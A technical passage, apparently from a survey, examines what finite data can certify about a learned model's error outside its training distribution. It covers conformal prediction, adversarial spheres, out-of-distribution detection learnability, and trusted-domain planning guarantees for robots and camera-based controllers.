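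In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lowercase letters and tested on a mixture of lowercase and capitals. A variant of the algorithm that ignores labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same search for disagreeing classifiers to test for shifts that worsen a model's performance.

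### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the function in a class that makes the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) make the task easier by letting the learner reject the entire test set. If the learner accepts, its error on the test distribution must be at most ε with high probability. If the test inputs come from the training distribution, it must accept with high probability.

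One method compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, between the test inputs and the training distribution. If the low-degree moments match, every low-degree polynomial has nearly the same average under both distributions. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a low-degree polynomial, so if they nearly agree on training inputs, they nearly agree on test inputs. The method works for functions that fit tightly between two low-degree polynomials, including small decision trees and intersections of a few halfspaces.

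For linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs, one method combines moments with disagreement regions. The disagreement region alone works well if the boundary passes through the center of the data, but in general it takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension d. When the boundary is far from the center, nearly every sample has the same label, and the agreement region is just the convex hull of the samples, which in high dimensions contains almost no new points. In that case the method uses moments to check that almost all the test inputs fall on the same side as well, and if they do, it predicts that side's label everywhere.

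For some classes of functions, certification still takes too long to be practical. For a fixed accuracy, learning an unknown convex set from Gaussian inputs takes time of roughly 2^√d when the distribution doesn't shift, but certifying the result on an arbitrary test distribution takes 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0. The positive results also assume that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, which camera images do not.

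*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that efficient learning needs some such assumption. It proves that if the training distribution can be anything, an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets can be converted into one for rejecting single inputs. When a learner rejects a test set, it has detected some difference from the training data. The conversion amplifies that difference by splitting the input space into pieces until, on each piece, either the learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one distribution, training or test. It then rejects the pieces that consist almost entirely of test inputs. An efficient method for linear classifiers under arbitrary training distributions would therefore also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, how to efficiently learn logical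 formulas in disjunctive normal form.

The obstacle disappears if the learner can request the correct label for inputs of its choice. Suppose the true label is the sign of w · x, where w and x have length 1, and the learner uses such requests to find an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w. Whenever |ŵ · x| is at least 2γ/3, the signs of ŵ · x and w · x agree. The learner's answers are therefore guaranteed correct in this region, and checking whether an input belongs to it takes one weighted sum. The full algorithm repeats this step on transformed data until it covers nearly all the training inputs. An engineer with a trustworthy simulator might be able to supply the labels, but the guarantee holds only if the true rule is linear.

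Work published in 2025 extended testable learning to neural networks, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a new standard for judging a learner's error.

### Smooth functions beyond the data

Many functions in physics and engineering are extremely smooth, unlike classifiers, which jump between labels. *Into the danger zone* studies holomorphic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point, including complex ones. The exact values of such a function on any short interval determine it everywhere it remains holomorphic.

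But when the data are finite and noisy, a good fit isn't enough for stable extrapolation. For example, a polynomial of degree 20 can stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and still reach about 5 million at 1.343. The paper therefore assumes that the function is also bounded for complex inputs in a region around the training data, and limits the complexity of the fitted polynomial or network according to the amount of data.

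The training inputs spread evenly over a cube in which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. With m noiseless examples, the largest error anywhere in a bigger box is at most about

C (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p),

where p is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for smoother functions. At p = 1/2, the error falls roughly like 1/m. This is a uniform error bound on a region that includes inputs outside the hull of the training data, and it does not depend on how test inputs are distributed within the box.

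One test function has 32 coordinates and remains holomorphic until its first coordinate reaches −3. The theory guarantees convergence if every coordinate stays within 1.343 of zero. In 32 dimensions, this modest extension of each coordinate's range gives a cube with about 12,500 times the volume of the training cube. In experiments, the error still shrank with more data when the limit was 1.8, which gives a cube with about 150 million times the training cube's volume.

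Added dimensions can help because the theory assumes that later coordinates affect the function more smoothly. In the test function, the second coordinate causes no problems until it reaches −9, and the tenth causes none until −201. The box can therefore be wider in those directions. Under the theory, the 32nd coordinate can range over an interval up to about seven times as wide as its training interval.

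The paper calls this a "blessing of high dimensionality", but it arises partly because the error inside the training region already falls more slowly in high dimensions. In one dimension, the error inside the training interval falls exponentially with the complexity of the fit, and stable extrapolation loses that exponential rate. With very many coordinates, the error inside the cube falls only as a power of m, and extending every side by a suitable constant factor leaves that power unchanged.

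Ordinary neural networks also extrapolated in the experiments, but they needed much more data to do so. For a standard six-input model of an electrical circuit, halving the error took about 6 times as much data inside the training cube and about 38 times as much over a cube with sides 1.3 times as long.

A safety case could not use the bound as it stands. The constant C depends on how smooth the true function is in each coordinate, which is usually unknown. The theorem for networks covers only specially constructed networks, and the polynomial method behind it is generally impractical to compute.

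### Networks that continue in straight lines

Rocha and colleagues give a much more pessimistic account of extrapolation. The outermost linear pieces of a ReLU network continue forever beyond the data. If such a network learns x² between −3 and 3 and ends with a slope of about 6, it continues as roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and the error grows as x increases. Rocha and colleagues found the same failure with GELU, a smoother type of unit that many language models use. At x = 200 the GELU network returned about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

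The exceptions support a view based on function classes, in which a network extrapolates reliably only if its class contains the true function and the training data distinguish it from the others. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and it extrapolates with almost no error if the training data include the corner at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data covering only three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven.

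Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This claim is too strong if generalizing means having a small error. The theorems in *Into the danger zone* show that, for holomorphic functions such as x², approximations that are never exact can still become as accurate as desired on a fixed larger box. The divergence appears when the network stays fixed and the input moves farther and farther away. It isn't universal, since Rocha and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted toward a constant output instead.

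Their best evidence concerns the function sin(x² + y²). They trained on 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested at distances of 2.2 to 4. A search over formulas recovered the correct rule, which repeats every 2π in x² + y². Because of this repetition, 56.3% of the distant queries are equivalent to values of x² + y² that the training data cover. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.4 on those queries, although the function only takes values from −1 to 1. Distance from the data was worse than chance at identifying the queries that the data do not determine. When one of these was paired with a query that the data do determine, the determined query was farther away in 69% of pairs.

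The 56.3% figure depends on which functions are considered possible. The data determine the answers to none of the new queries if the function could be anything, and to 56.3% of them if its period is known. Anyone who accepts the recovered formula can evaluate it at every query. The training data covered only 0.61 of one period, so the belief that the function repeats comes from the formula, which the search could find only because its list of operations included the sine.

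### Comparing the two distributions

Another approach seems to avoid choosing a function class. Researchers often assume that the density of test inputs, q(x), is at most some constant Λ times the density of training inputs, p(x), for every input x. Any set of inputs is then at most Λ times as probable under the test distribution as under the training distribution, so a model's error rate is also at most Λ times as high, whatever the true function is.

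*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how restrictive it is to assume a bounded density ratio. The paper studies medical and social data in which some people received a treatment and others did not. A standard assumption, called strict overlap, is that each person's chance of treatment given their characteristics is between η and 1 − η. If the two groups are equally large and η = 0.1, the ratio of their densities must stay between 1/9 and 9.

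These limits bound how far apart the averages of the two groups can be. For p independent characteristics, each with standard deviation 1, the average difference per characteristic is at most 2.67/√p, so the two groups' averages must become nearly equal as p grows. The bound is 0.24 for 128 characteristics and 0.007 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image.

However, the bound need not shrink if the input variables are strongly correlated, with a few underlying factors accounting for most of the variation. Pixels are strongly correlated, so a change in overall brightness could count as inside the support, while many small, unrelated changes could not.

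If the training and test inputs are both Gaussian, the ratio can have both an upper limit and a positive lower limit only if the two distributions are identical. For example, if the training inputs have mean 0 and the test inputs have mean μ, both with standard deviation 1, the ratio at x is e^(μx − μ²/2), which has no upper limit unless μ = 0. The error inequality needs only an upper limit, so the test distribution can be a narrower Gaussian. But if the test inputs have standard deviation 0.9 instead of 1 in each of 1,000 coordinates, the smallest possible Λ is about 6 × 10^45, which is too large for the inequality to give a useful bound on the test error.

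D'Amour and colleagues also prove that under strict overlap with groups of equal size, no classifier can tell the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. Engineers can use this bound to refute the assumption. If a classifier can distinguish images from the old and new cameras 99% of the time, η is at most 0.01.

They add that researchers willing to assume something about how outcomes depend on the characteristics can accept weaker overlap. The amount of overlap needed therefore depends on the function class.

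### The class has to contain the truth

The main objection to this approach is that its guarantees fail if the true function is outside the class. In the threshold example, if the label returns to 0 above 50, every threshold that fits the data gives the same wrong label at 1,000. No finite dataset can confirm that the class contains the true function, although it can rule the class out if no function in it fits the data.

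Being slightly wrong about the class also weakens the guarantees more than one might expect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best function in the class errs on a share η of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is about 10% when η = 0.01. In testable learning, the error bound likewise cannot fall below a constant multiple of the smallest combined training and test error that any function in the class achieves.

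Defenders can reply that every other definition also relies on such an assumption without stating it. Balls around training points guarantee accuracy only if the true function has a limited slope, and the error bound for the convex hull requires limited curvature. A density level set places no limits on the function, so it implies nothing about errors inside the set. Rocha and colleagues make a similar argument about networks. Many functions fit the training data, so the architecture and training method must determine which one a network learns, and nobody has written down the assumption they embody.

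The reply is right, but stating an assumption does not make it true. For the braking car, we have a credible class of functions from physics, because stopping distance at constant deceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, and a few measurements determine the constant. For the camera network that estimates the distance to the obstacle, nobody can name a class that is certain to contain the true function from images to distances and is small enough for the training data to determine that function's value on new images.

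## What finite data can and cannot certify about a region

Without a credible function class for the camera network, its engineers would have to rely on tests to show that the network is right about inputs inside a region. Tests can establish coverage and average error with modest amounts of data in any number of dimensions, but they cannot establish a uniform error bound.

### Coverage from a thousand images

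Split conformal prediction sets a threshold on a score so that a new input meets it with a chosen probability. The score can be any number computed from an input, such as its distance to the nearest training example in feature space. The method has three steps:

1. Train the model and fix the score on one part of the data.
2. Compute the score of each of n held-out inputs.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

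With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The region S contains every input that scores at or below it, and a new input falls in S with probability at least 99%.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new and held-out inputs would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 990 in 1,000 chance of ranking 990 or lower, and ties can only raise that chance. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) adds that without ties the coverage is almost exactly 1 − α, whatever model the engineers used.

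The proof does not depend on the dimension or the shape of the distribution, but the held-out inputs must not have been used to train the model or design the score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) ensures this by assuming that the earlier data are independent of both the held-out inputs and the new one. The 99% is an average over possible held-out sets. The true coverage varies from set to set, and with 999 inputs it lies between 98.4% and 99.5% in nine cases out of ten.

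We can't infer a network's error rate from coverage this easy to achieve. The region would still have 99% coverage if the score were a random number unrelated to the image, or if the network were wrong on every image.

Engineers who know the correct outputs for the held-out inputs can use the model's error as the score. The error on a new input then stays at or below the 990th smallest held-out error 99% of the time. But Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that such a probability averages over inputs and does not apply to any particular one. The guarantee still holds if 1% of images show a wet runway and the network fails on all of them.

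### Three divided by n

Suppose a model makes no error larger than ε on n independent test inputs. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% at p ≈ 3/n, so p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 trials without a failure bound the rate below 0.1, 299 below 0.01 and 2,995 below 0.001.

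This also takes few tests compared with the requirements in earlier sections. The braking benchmark described below has 238 steps. To keep the chance of any failure during those steps under one in a thousand, the failure rate per step must be below about 4 × 10^−6. Showing that it is takes about 714,000 independent tests without a failure, which a simulator could supply.

Finite tests provide less evidence about very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests designed to make language models produce harmful output. A clean result on 520 prompts barely distinguishes a model that fails once in a thousand prompts from one that fails once in two thousand, because it multiplies the odds in favor of the worse model by 0.77. If the worse rate is below about 1.4 × 10^−5 and the better rate is half of it, even 100,000 clean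 prompts can't cut those odds in half. Kaur concludes that developers need other evidence for such rare harms.

Testers can also account for kinds of failure they have not thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses repeated independent tests to control the probability that a new input triggers a kind of failure not yet seen. The method needs a procedure for deciding whether two failures are of the same kind, and its result is still a probability for random inputs.

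### The set that every test misses

A uniform error bound has to hold at every point of S. Suppose the model is badly wrong on a subset of S with probability 10^−9. A million random tests will all miss that subset 99.9% of the time. The rule of three still correctly puts the failure rate below 3 × 10^−6, but the uniform bound is false. More tests make the subsets they are likely to miss smaller, but don't eliminate them. Using a smaller region doesn't help either, because any region in which the inputs have a density contains subsets of arbitrarily small probability.

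A known Lipschitz constant would rule out narrow errors between the test points, but only if every point of S were close to a test point. By the covering count, the number of tests needed for this grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

In high dimensions, a set of inputs can be so improbable that a million tests never hit it, yet still lie close to nearly every ordinary input. Errors on such a set can therefore matter even though they are rare.

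### Adversarial spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a case in which the support is known exactly. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere it is on. Checking whether the point is more than 1.15 from the center classifies every input correctly.

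A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on each sphere is below 3 × 10^−7 with 95% confidence.

They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and taking small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer). After each step, they scaled the point back to its original length so that it stayed on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the random starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

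These errors, known as adversarial examples, lie on the true data manifold, a sphere with uniform density, so even an exact manifold or density test would accept them. They are counterexamples in this dataset to a common view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

The reason is geometric. A random point on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions has coordinates of about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. A polar cap that covers 1% of the sphere comes down to within 0.10 of the equator, so half of the sphere is within about 0.10 of the cap. An isoperimetric inequality shows that errors of the same total size in any other arrangement would be at least as close. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest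 error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used for halfspace depth. The exact areas of caps in 500 dimensions show how slowly this distance grows as errors become rarer.

| Share of the inner sphere that the model gets wrong | Half of the sphere, or more, is within this distance of an error | Clean random tests needed to rule out that share |
| --- | --- | --- |
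| 1% | 0.10 | 300 |
| 3 × 10^−7 | 0.22 | 10^7 |
| 10^−11 | 0.30 | 3 × 10^11 |
| 4 × 10^−31 | 0.50 | 7 × 10^30 |

The theorem applies to any model. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes, and found errors at distances close to the theoretical maximum. Only a lower error rate could have moved the errors much farther away. When they ran the same procedure in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, but they caution that this doesn't prove there were none.

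A simpler network's rule amounts to rotating the input to coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀ and checking whether Σ αᵢzᵢ² exceeds 1. The rule is perfect exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors in 20 million random tests, yet at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. At a random point, all the zᵢ² are small and similar in size, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. At a point along a single axis, the sum depends on only one coefficient, so errors can't cancel. Anyone who can read the coefficients can confirm or refute a uniform guarantee by checking whether all 500 are in the range.

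Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Minimizing average loss can therefore destroy a guarantee that holds for every input.

Real images are less symmetric than spheres. Most of the variation in MNIST is along a few directions, and Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set that contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away from a typical image. The geometry of MNIST does not require errors to be that close, so better training could move errors farther away without lowering the error rate.

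Later work both generalized and limited the result. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar theorem for any number of classes on a sphere, whatever the shape of the boundaries between them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that, with a modest amount of data, a different method gives a classifier for the two spheres that is nearly perfect even against an attacker. Close errors therefore result from having some errors, and the task does not make them unavoidable. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) converts an accurate classifier into a provably robust one, though for the spheres the resulting classifier tolerates smaller changes to the input than the best classifier would.

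The spectral paper also notes that nearest-neighbor classification fails on the outer sphere. A random point there is about 1.84 from another random point on the same sphere but about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one, so its nearest training example will usually have the wrong label. This is a problem for any definition of support as closeness to known examples.

*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) pairs each point on one of two spheres with its projection onto the other. Replacing every point with its partner leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the partners of a training set are as likely to be drawn as the training set itself. A network with a tiny error rate could still misclassify all of them.

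### Inputs that something has chosen

Conformal coverage and the rule of three both assume that new inputs are generated the same way as the tested ones. That assumption fails when a planner searches for inputs for which the model predicts a good outcome.

Suppose a model wrongly predicts an excellent outcome on one input in a million. A test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no errors. But a planner that compares ten million random candidates and picks the one with the best prediction will almost certainly pick one of the inputs the model gets wrong, even if every candidate is inside the region S. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) calls this model exploitation and acknowledges that keeping a system within its training distribution does not guarantee accurate predictions.

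Testers can also search for failures, as Gilmer and colleagues did. By Kaur's arithmetic, if a search would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single search that finds none divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same in the earlier comparison of one failure in a thousand with one in two thousand. But the two percentages are hard to know, and a search that finds no failure doesn't rule out a stronger search finding one.

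Exchangeability also fails when a system's own actions determine its next input. In one braking run of 238 camera frames, each frame closely resembles the one before, so the frames are not 238 independent tests. For dependent data, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) replaces the coverage guarantee of 1 − α with one of 1 − α − η, and this weaker guarantee is useful only if someone can show that η is small.

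Engineers can also calibrate on whole runs. If a run's score is the highest score at any of its steps, then 999 recorded runs give a threshold that a new run stays within from start to finish with probability at least 99%. This guarantee holds for one fixed controller in unchanged conditions. A new controller visits different states, so engineers need to record new runs for it.

Fannjiang and colleagues study a case in which the designers know how the new inputs arise. A protein engineer trains a model on measured proteins, then uses it to propose new ones with higher predicted quality. The laws of nature that link a protein to its quality stay the same, but the choice of proteins now depends on the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift, and they list self-driving cars that steer by computer vision as another example. Their remedy is to weight each data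 point by the ratio

(density under the design procedure) / (density under the training distribution)

before choosing the threshold. This restores the coverage guarantee, on average over designs, as long as the training distribution gives some density to everything the designer might propose.

One method gives each designed sequence a range of plausible values that is meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In a test on the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with more than 8 million measured sequences, the ranges met that target at every setting, from cautious to aggressive. But at the most aggressive setting, more than 17% of the designs, those farthest from the data, received an infinite range, which gives no information about the true value.

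*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) already known to be safe and considers increasingly aggressive alternatives. Estimating the risk of each one and choosing the most aggressive that looks safe introduces a bias, because the choice favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate. The method instead sets a cap, β, on how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe policy does. It raises β only as long as every value up to that point meets the risk limit, with a correction for the finite sample. This bounds average risk if the environment itself does not change.

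This kind of cap limits how much a search can amplify a rare error. If the safe policy takes a dangerous action once in a million times, the new policy takes it at most β times as often. But the caps multiply over many steps. With β = 1.1 at each of 238 steps, a particular sequence of actions could become 7 billion times as likely.

### Learning to reject what nobody has seen

A detector that recognized every foreign input would at least confine the system to inputs where its tests apply. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extended from a 2022 conference paper) answers mathematically whether training data alone can produce such a detector. The learner sees only genuine inputs and must later separate them from foreign ones. It succeeds if, for every pair of genuine and foreign distributions under consideration, its error rate approaches the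 best possible as the training set grows.

If any pair of genuine and foreign input distributions is allowed, no learner can succeed on all of them. Where genuine and foreign inputs overlap, the best decision depends on how common the foreign ones are, and the training data contain no information about that.

Detection can be unlearnable even when genuine and foreign inputs don't overlap. Suppose that genuine inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 except for one tiny gap, and that all foreign inputs fall in that gap. Any finite sample also leaves gaps between neighboring points, so we can't tell from it which gap is real. A detector that rejects inputs in all these gaps will reject nearly every new genuine input, while one that accepts them will accept the foreign inputs too. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses an argument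 of this kind to prove that disjoint supports don't guarantee learnability, even if the learner may take as many samples as it likes before it stops. This disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. If 10% of test inputs are foreign, no method can guarantee an error rate below 9% for all disjoint pairs, and accepting everything already achieves 10%.

Detection becomes possible under extra assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard neural-network detectors and disjoint supports, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it helps little with 10^308 possible runway images, because in the worst case the learner would have to see a large share of the genuine ones. They also prove that detection is learnable when some detector in a class of limited complexity makes no errors and the combined density of genuine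 and foreign inputs, relative to a fixed background, stays between two positive limits. The upper limit prevents foreign inputs from being concentrated in a tiny gap.

Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results match several of the rival definitions of support. All of them assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Region that the learner accepts | Can the sample size be fixed in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
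| Foreign inputs are more than a known distance τ from the genuine support | Balls of radius τ around the training points | Yes, if the genuine support has a known maximum width |
| Foreign inputs have a density with a known limit on how sharply it varies | Balls of a small enough radius | Yes, on the same condition |
| Genuine inputs have a density with such a limit | Places where the estimated density is high | Yes, on the same condition |
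| The genuine support is convex and its inputs have a density | The convex hull of the training points | No |

If the support is convex, the hull of the training points contains nothing from outside it, but may leave out almost all new inputs from inside it. In Garov and Chaudhuri's example, nearly all the probability lies on a circle and the small remainder lies inside it. As with the ring of twelve training points, the hull of a sample from the circle contains almost no new points from the circle. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules out this exact case, but distributions with densities can come so close to it that no fixed sample size is enough to ensure that the hull contains most new inputs.

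For the first row of the table, Fang and colleagues note that Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector also succeeds in the limit if the input space is bounded. The number of training points it needs again depends on the covering count. The distance τ depends on inputs that nobody has collected, so no amount of training data can confirm it. Where features collapse, as they did for the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' work, no positive τ exists.

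Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Even a perfect detector would not prove the uniform error bound. The misclassified points that Gilmer and colleagues found lie on the two spheres, so a perfect detector would accept all of them.

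## Guarantees that have been built on a definition of support

Several research groups have built safety guarantees on one of these regions anyway. Each overcomes the limits of random testing by relying on an assumption that tests cannot confirm. The three best-developed approaches use balls around the training data, density level sets, and the set of images a generator can produce.

### A planner that stays near its data

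Knuth and colleagues plan a robot's movements with a learned model of its motion. The model takes a state and a control command and predicts the next state. Their region S, the trusted domain, is a union of balls of radius r around training examples, each of which pairs a state with a command. The nearest-neighbor error inequality then gives a single bound for the whole region:

ε = L × b + e.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the model's error, b is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training example, and e is the largest training error.

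| | Two-dimensional system | Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State and control dimensions | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Training examples | 9,000 | 9 million | 2,475 |
| Estimated L | 0.118 | 0.216 | 0.088 |
| Guaranteed ε | 0.215 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| Worst distance from the plan in simulation | 0.199 | about 0.01 | 0.038 |

The last row is the robot's distance from its planned path, which a feedback rule keeps within the same ε. When the robot is within ε of its planned state, it uses the command that the learned model predicts will take it exactly to the next planned state. Inside the region, the true motion differs from the learned one by at most ε, so the robot is again within ε of the plan, and errors don't add up from step to step. In the two-dimensional system, robots that followed trusted plans without feedback strayed by 12.8 on average. With feedback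 but without the trusted domain, they strayed by 8.7.

Checking that a planned step is far enough inside the region takes only a nearest-neighbor search. If L is below 1 and r is above e/(1 − L), the step is far enough inside when at least one training example lies within r − ε of it.

The guarantee requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, which is unknown. Knuth and colleagues draw many random pairs of inputs, record the steepest slope of the error among them, and repeat. By extreme value theory, these maxima should follow one of three types of distribution as the number of pairs grows. If that distribution has a finite upper endpoint, the endpoint is L. They fit such a distribution to the maxima and add a margin to the estimated endpoint so that the result is at least L with probability ρ = 0.975. The planner needs three Lipschitz constants, so its overall confidence is ρ³,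 or about 93%. This figure does not fall as the robot takes more steps, because it covers only the uncertainty about whether the estimated constants are high enough.

However, the 93% holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. A finite sample can still miss a narrow spike in the error. The fitted curve passed a goodness-of-fit test in every experiment, but that is weak evidence about the curve's extreme end.

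Tightening the bound by halving the gap b over the same region would take about 4,096 times as much data, or 37 billion examples instead of 9 million, because in the quadrotor's 12 dimensions a ball of half the radius has 1/4,096 of the volume. This would at best halve ε, to 0.067.

The robot arm has more dimensions and far fewer examples, but its bound is no worse. The arm's data came from an expert's movements and small variations on them, so the trusted domain follows those movements closely and excludes nearly everything else the arm could do. A planner can work within such a small domain because it determines where the robot goes.

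The method also requires at least as many controls as state variables, so that the robot can return to its plan in one step. It assumes that the true motion contains no randomness, because with random motion the same state and command can lead to two different results. The slope between them is infinite, so no finite L exists.

### The same planner with a camera

Three of the same researchers later extended the method to camera images in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022). They tested it on a simulated car, among other robots. The car's camera records color and depth at 48 by 48 pixels, or 9,216 numbers per image, from which a network estimates the car's position and heading.

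They define the trusted domain by the car's state and the layout of the scene instead of by pixels. The 250,000 training images cover a range of values for eight numbers: two for the car's position, one for its heading and one for the position of each of five obstacles. Halving the gap between examples therefore takes 256 times as much data, whereas in pixel space it would take about 10^2,774 times as much.

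This reduction assumes that each camera image depends only on the car's state, the obstacle positions and a limited amount of sensor noise. The network's error without noise is then a function of eight numbers, and an error bound of the same kind applies. Noise increases this bound by its largest possible size times the network's Lipschitz constant in pixel space, which allows for noise in the worst direction. A new kind of lighting would break the assumption, and checking the eight numbers would not reveal the change.

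In the simulations, the car finished at an average of 0.175 times its initial distance from the plan. With a planner that ignored the trusted domain, it finished at 17 times that distance. As in the earlier work, the researchers estimated the Lipschitz constants from samples, and the confidence in those estimates holds only in the limit.

### Staying where data are common

Many systems cannot return to a plan in one step. A car can be in a familiar state but moving too fast to avoid an unfamiliar one. A density threshold that checks only the current state and action would let it continue.

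Kang and colleagues look ahead with a Lyapunov density model. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays near a resting point. Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to the state f(s, a), and that P(s, a) is the density of the training data. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G with two properties:

1. For every state s and action a, some next action a′ satisfies G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
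2. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a) everywhere.

The theorem states that if G(s, a) is at most −log c at the start, some sequence of actions keeps the density at or above c forever. The first property means the system can always choose a next action that does not raise G, so G can stay at or below −log c. The second property means the density is at least e^(−G), which is then at least c.

Suppose one action has a density of 0.3 but leads to states where no action has a density above 0.001. Another has a density of 0.1, and later actions can keep the density at that level. A density threshold of 0.05 accepts both. The least restrictive choice of G is the negative log of the lowest density along the system's best possible future, which is 6.9 for the first action and 2.3 for the second. The limit on G is −log 0.05, or 3.0, so the model rejects the first action.

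How much of the high-density region is safe to stay in depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues show this with a simple system that spirals outward when left alone. Only a tiny part of the region is safe when the data come from random actions, but most of it is safe when they come from a controller that steadied the system.

In practice, engineers have to learn both P and G from data, which weakens the guarantee. If the learning method discounts the future by a factor γ per step, the guaranteed log density after t steps worsens by a factor of γ^(−t). For γ = 0.99 and the 238 steps of the braking benchmark, that factor is about 11, so a starting guarantee of probability 0.01 falls to about 10^−22, even if every other error is zero. Systems that settle quickly enough don't need the discount and avoid this decay.

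The theorem guarantees that the system stays where data density is high, but Kang and colleagues caution that this "does not necessarily guarantee that the learned models or policies will be accurate". To bound how over-optimistic a planner can be, they assume that the error in predicted reward is at most a constant divided by √P(s, a), which links density to accuracy. This assumption can fail at the center of a high-dimensional Gaussian, where density is highest but almost no samples fall.

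The proof of the theorem never relies on P being a density. If we replace −log P with the distance to the nearest training example, the same argument shows that the system stays within a chosen distance of its data. Combined with a Lipschitz constant, this guarantee would also bound the model's error.

### Every image a generator can produce

Katz and colleagues apply the manifold view to images from the taxiing aircraft's camera. Their region S is the set of images their generator can produce, so the verifier has to search only the generator's four inputs (the two state variables and the two extra numbers) instead of 128 pixels.

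The verifier divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it bounds the steering angles the controller could choose, over every state in the cell and every value of the two extra numbers. It then marks all the cells the aircraft could reach one step later, and follows these links to find the starting cells that can never lead off the runway. These cover nearly all starts on the runway with a modest heading error. It also proves that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small area near the centerline within 16 seconds and stays there.

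Katz and colleagues use recall to test how well the generator matches the camera. For each training image, they find the closest image the generator can produce and measure the distance between the two in pixel values. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from white to black. Recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image.

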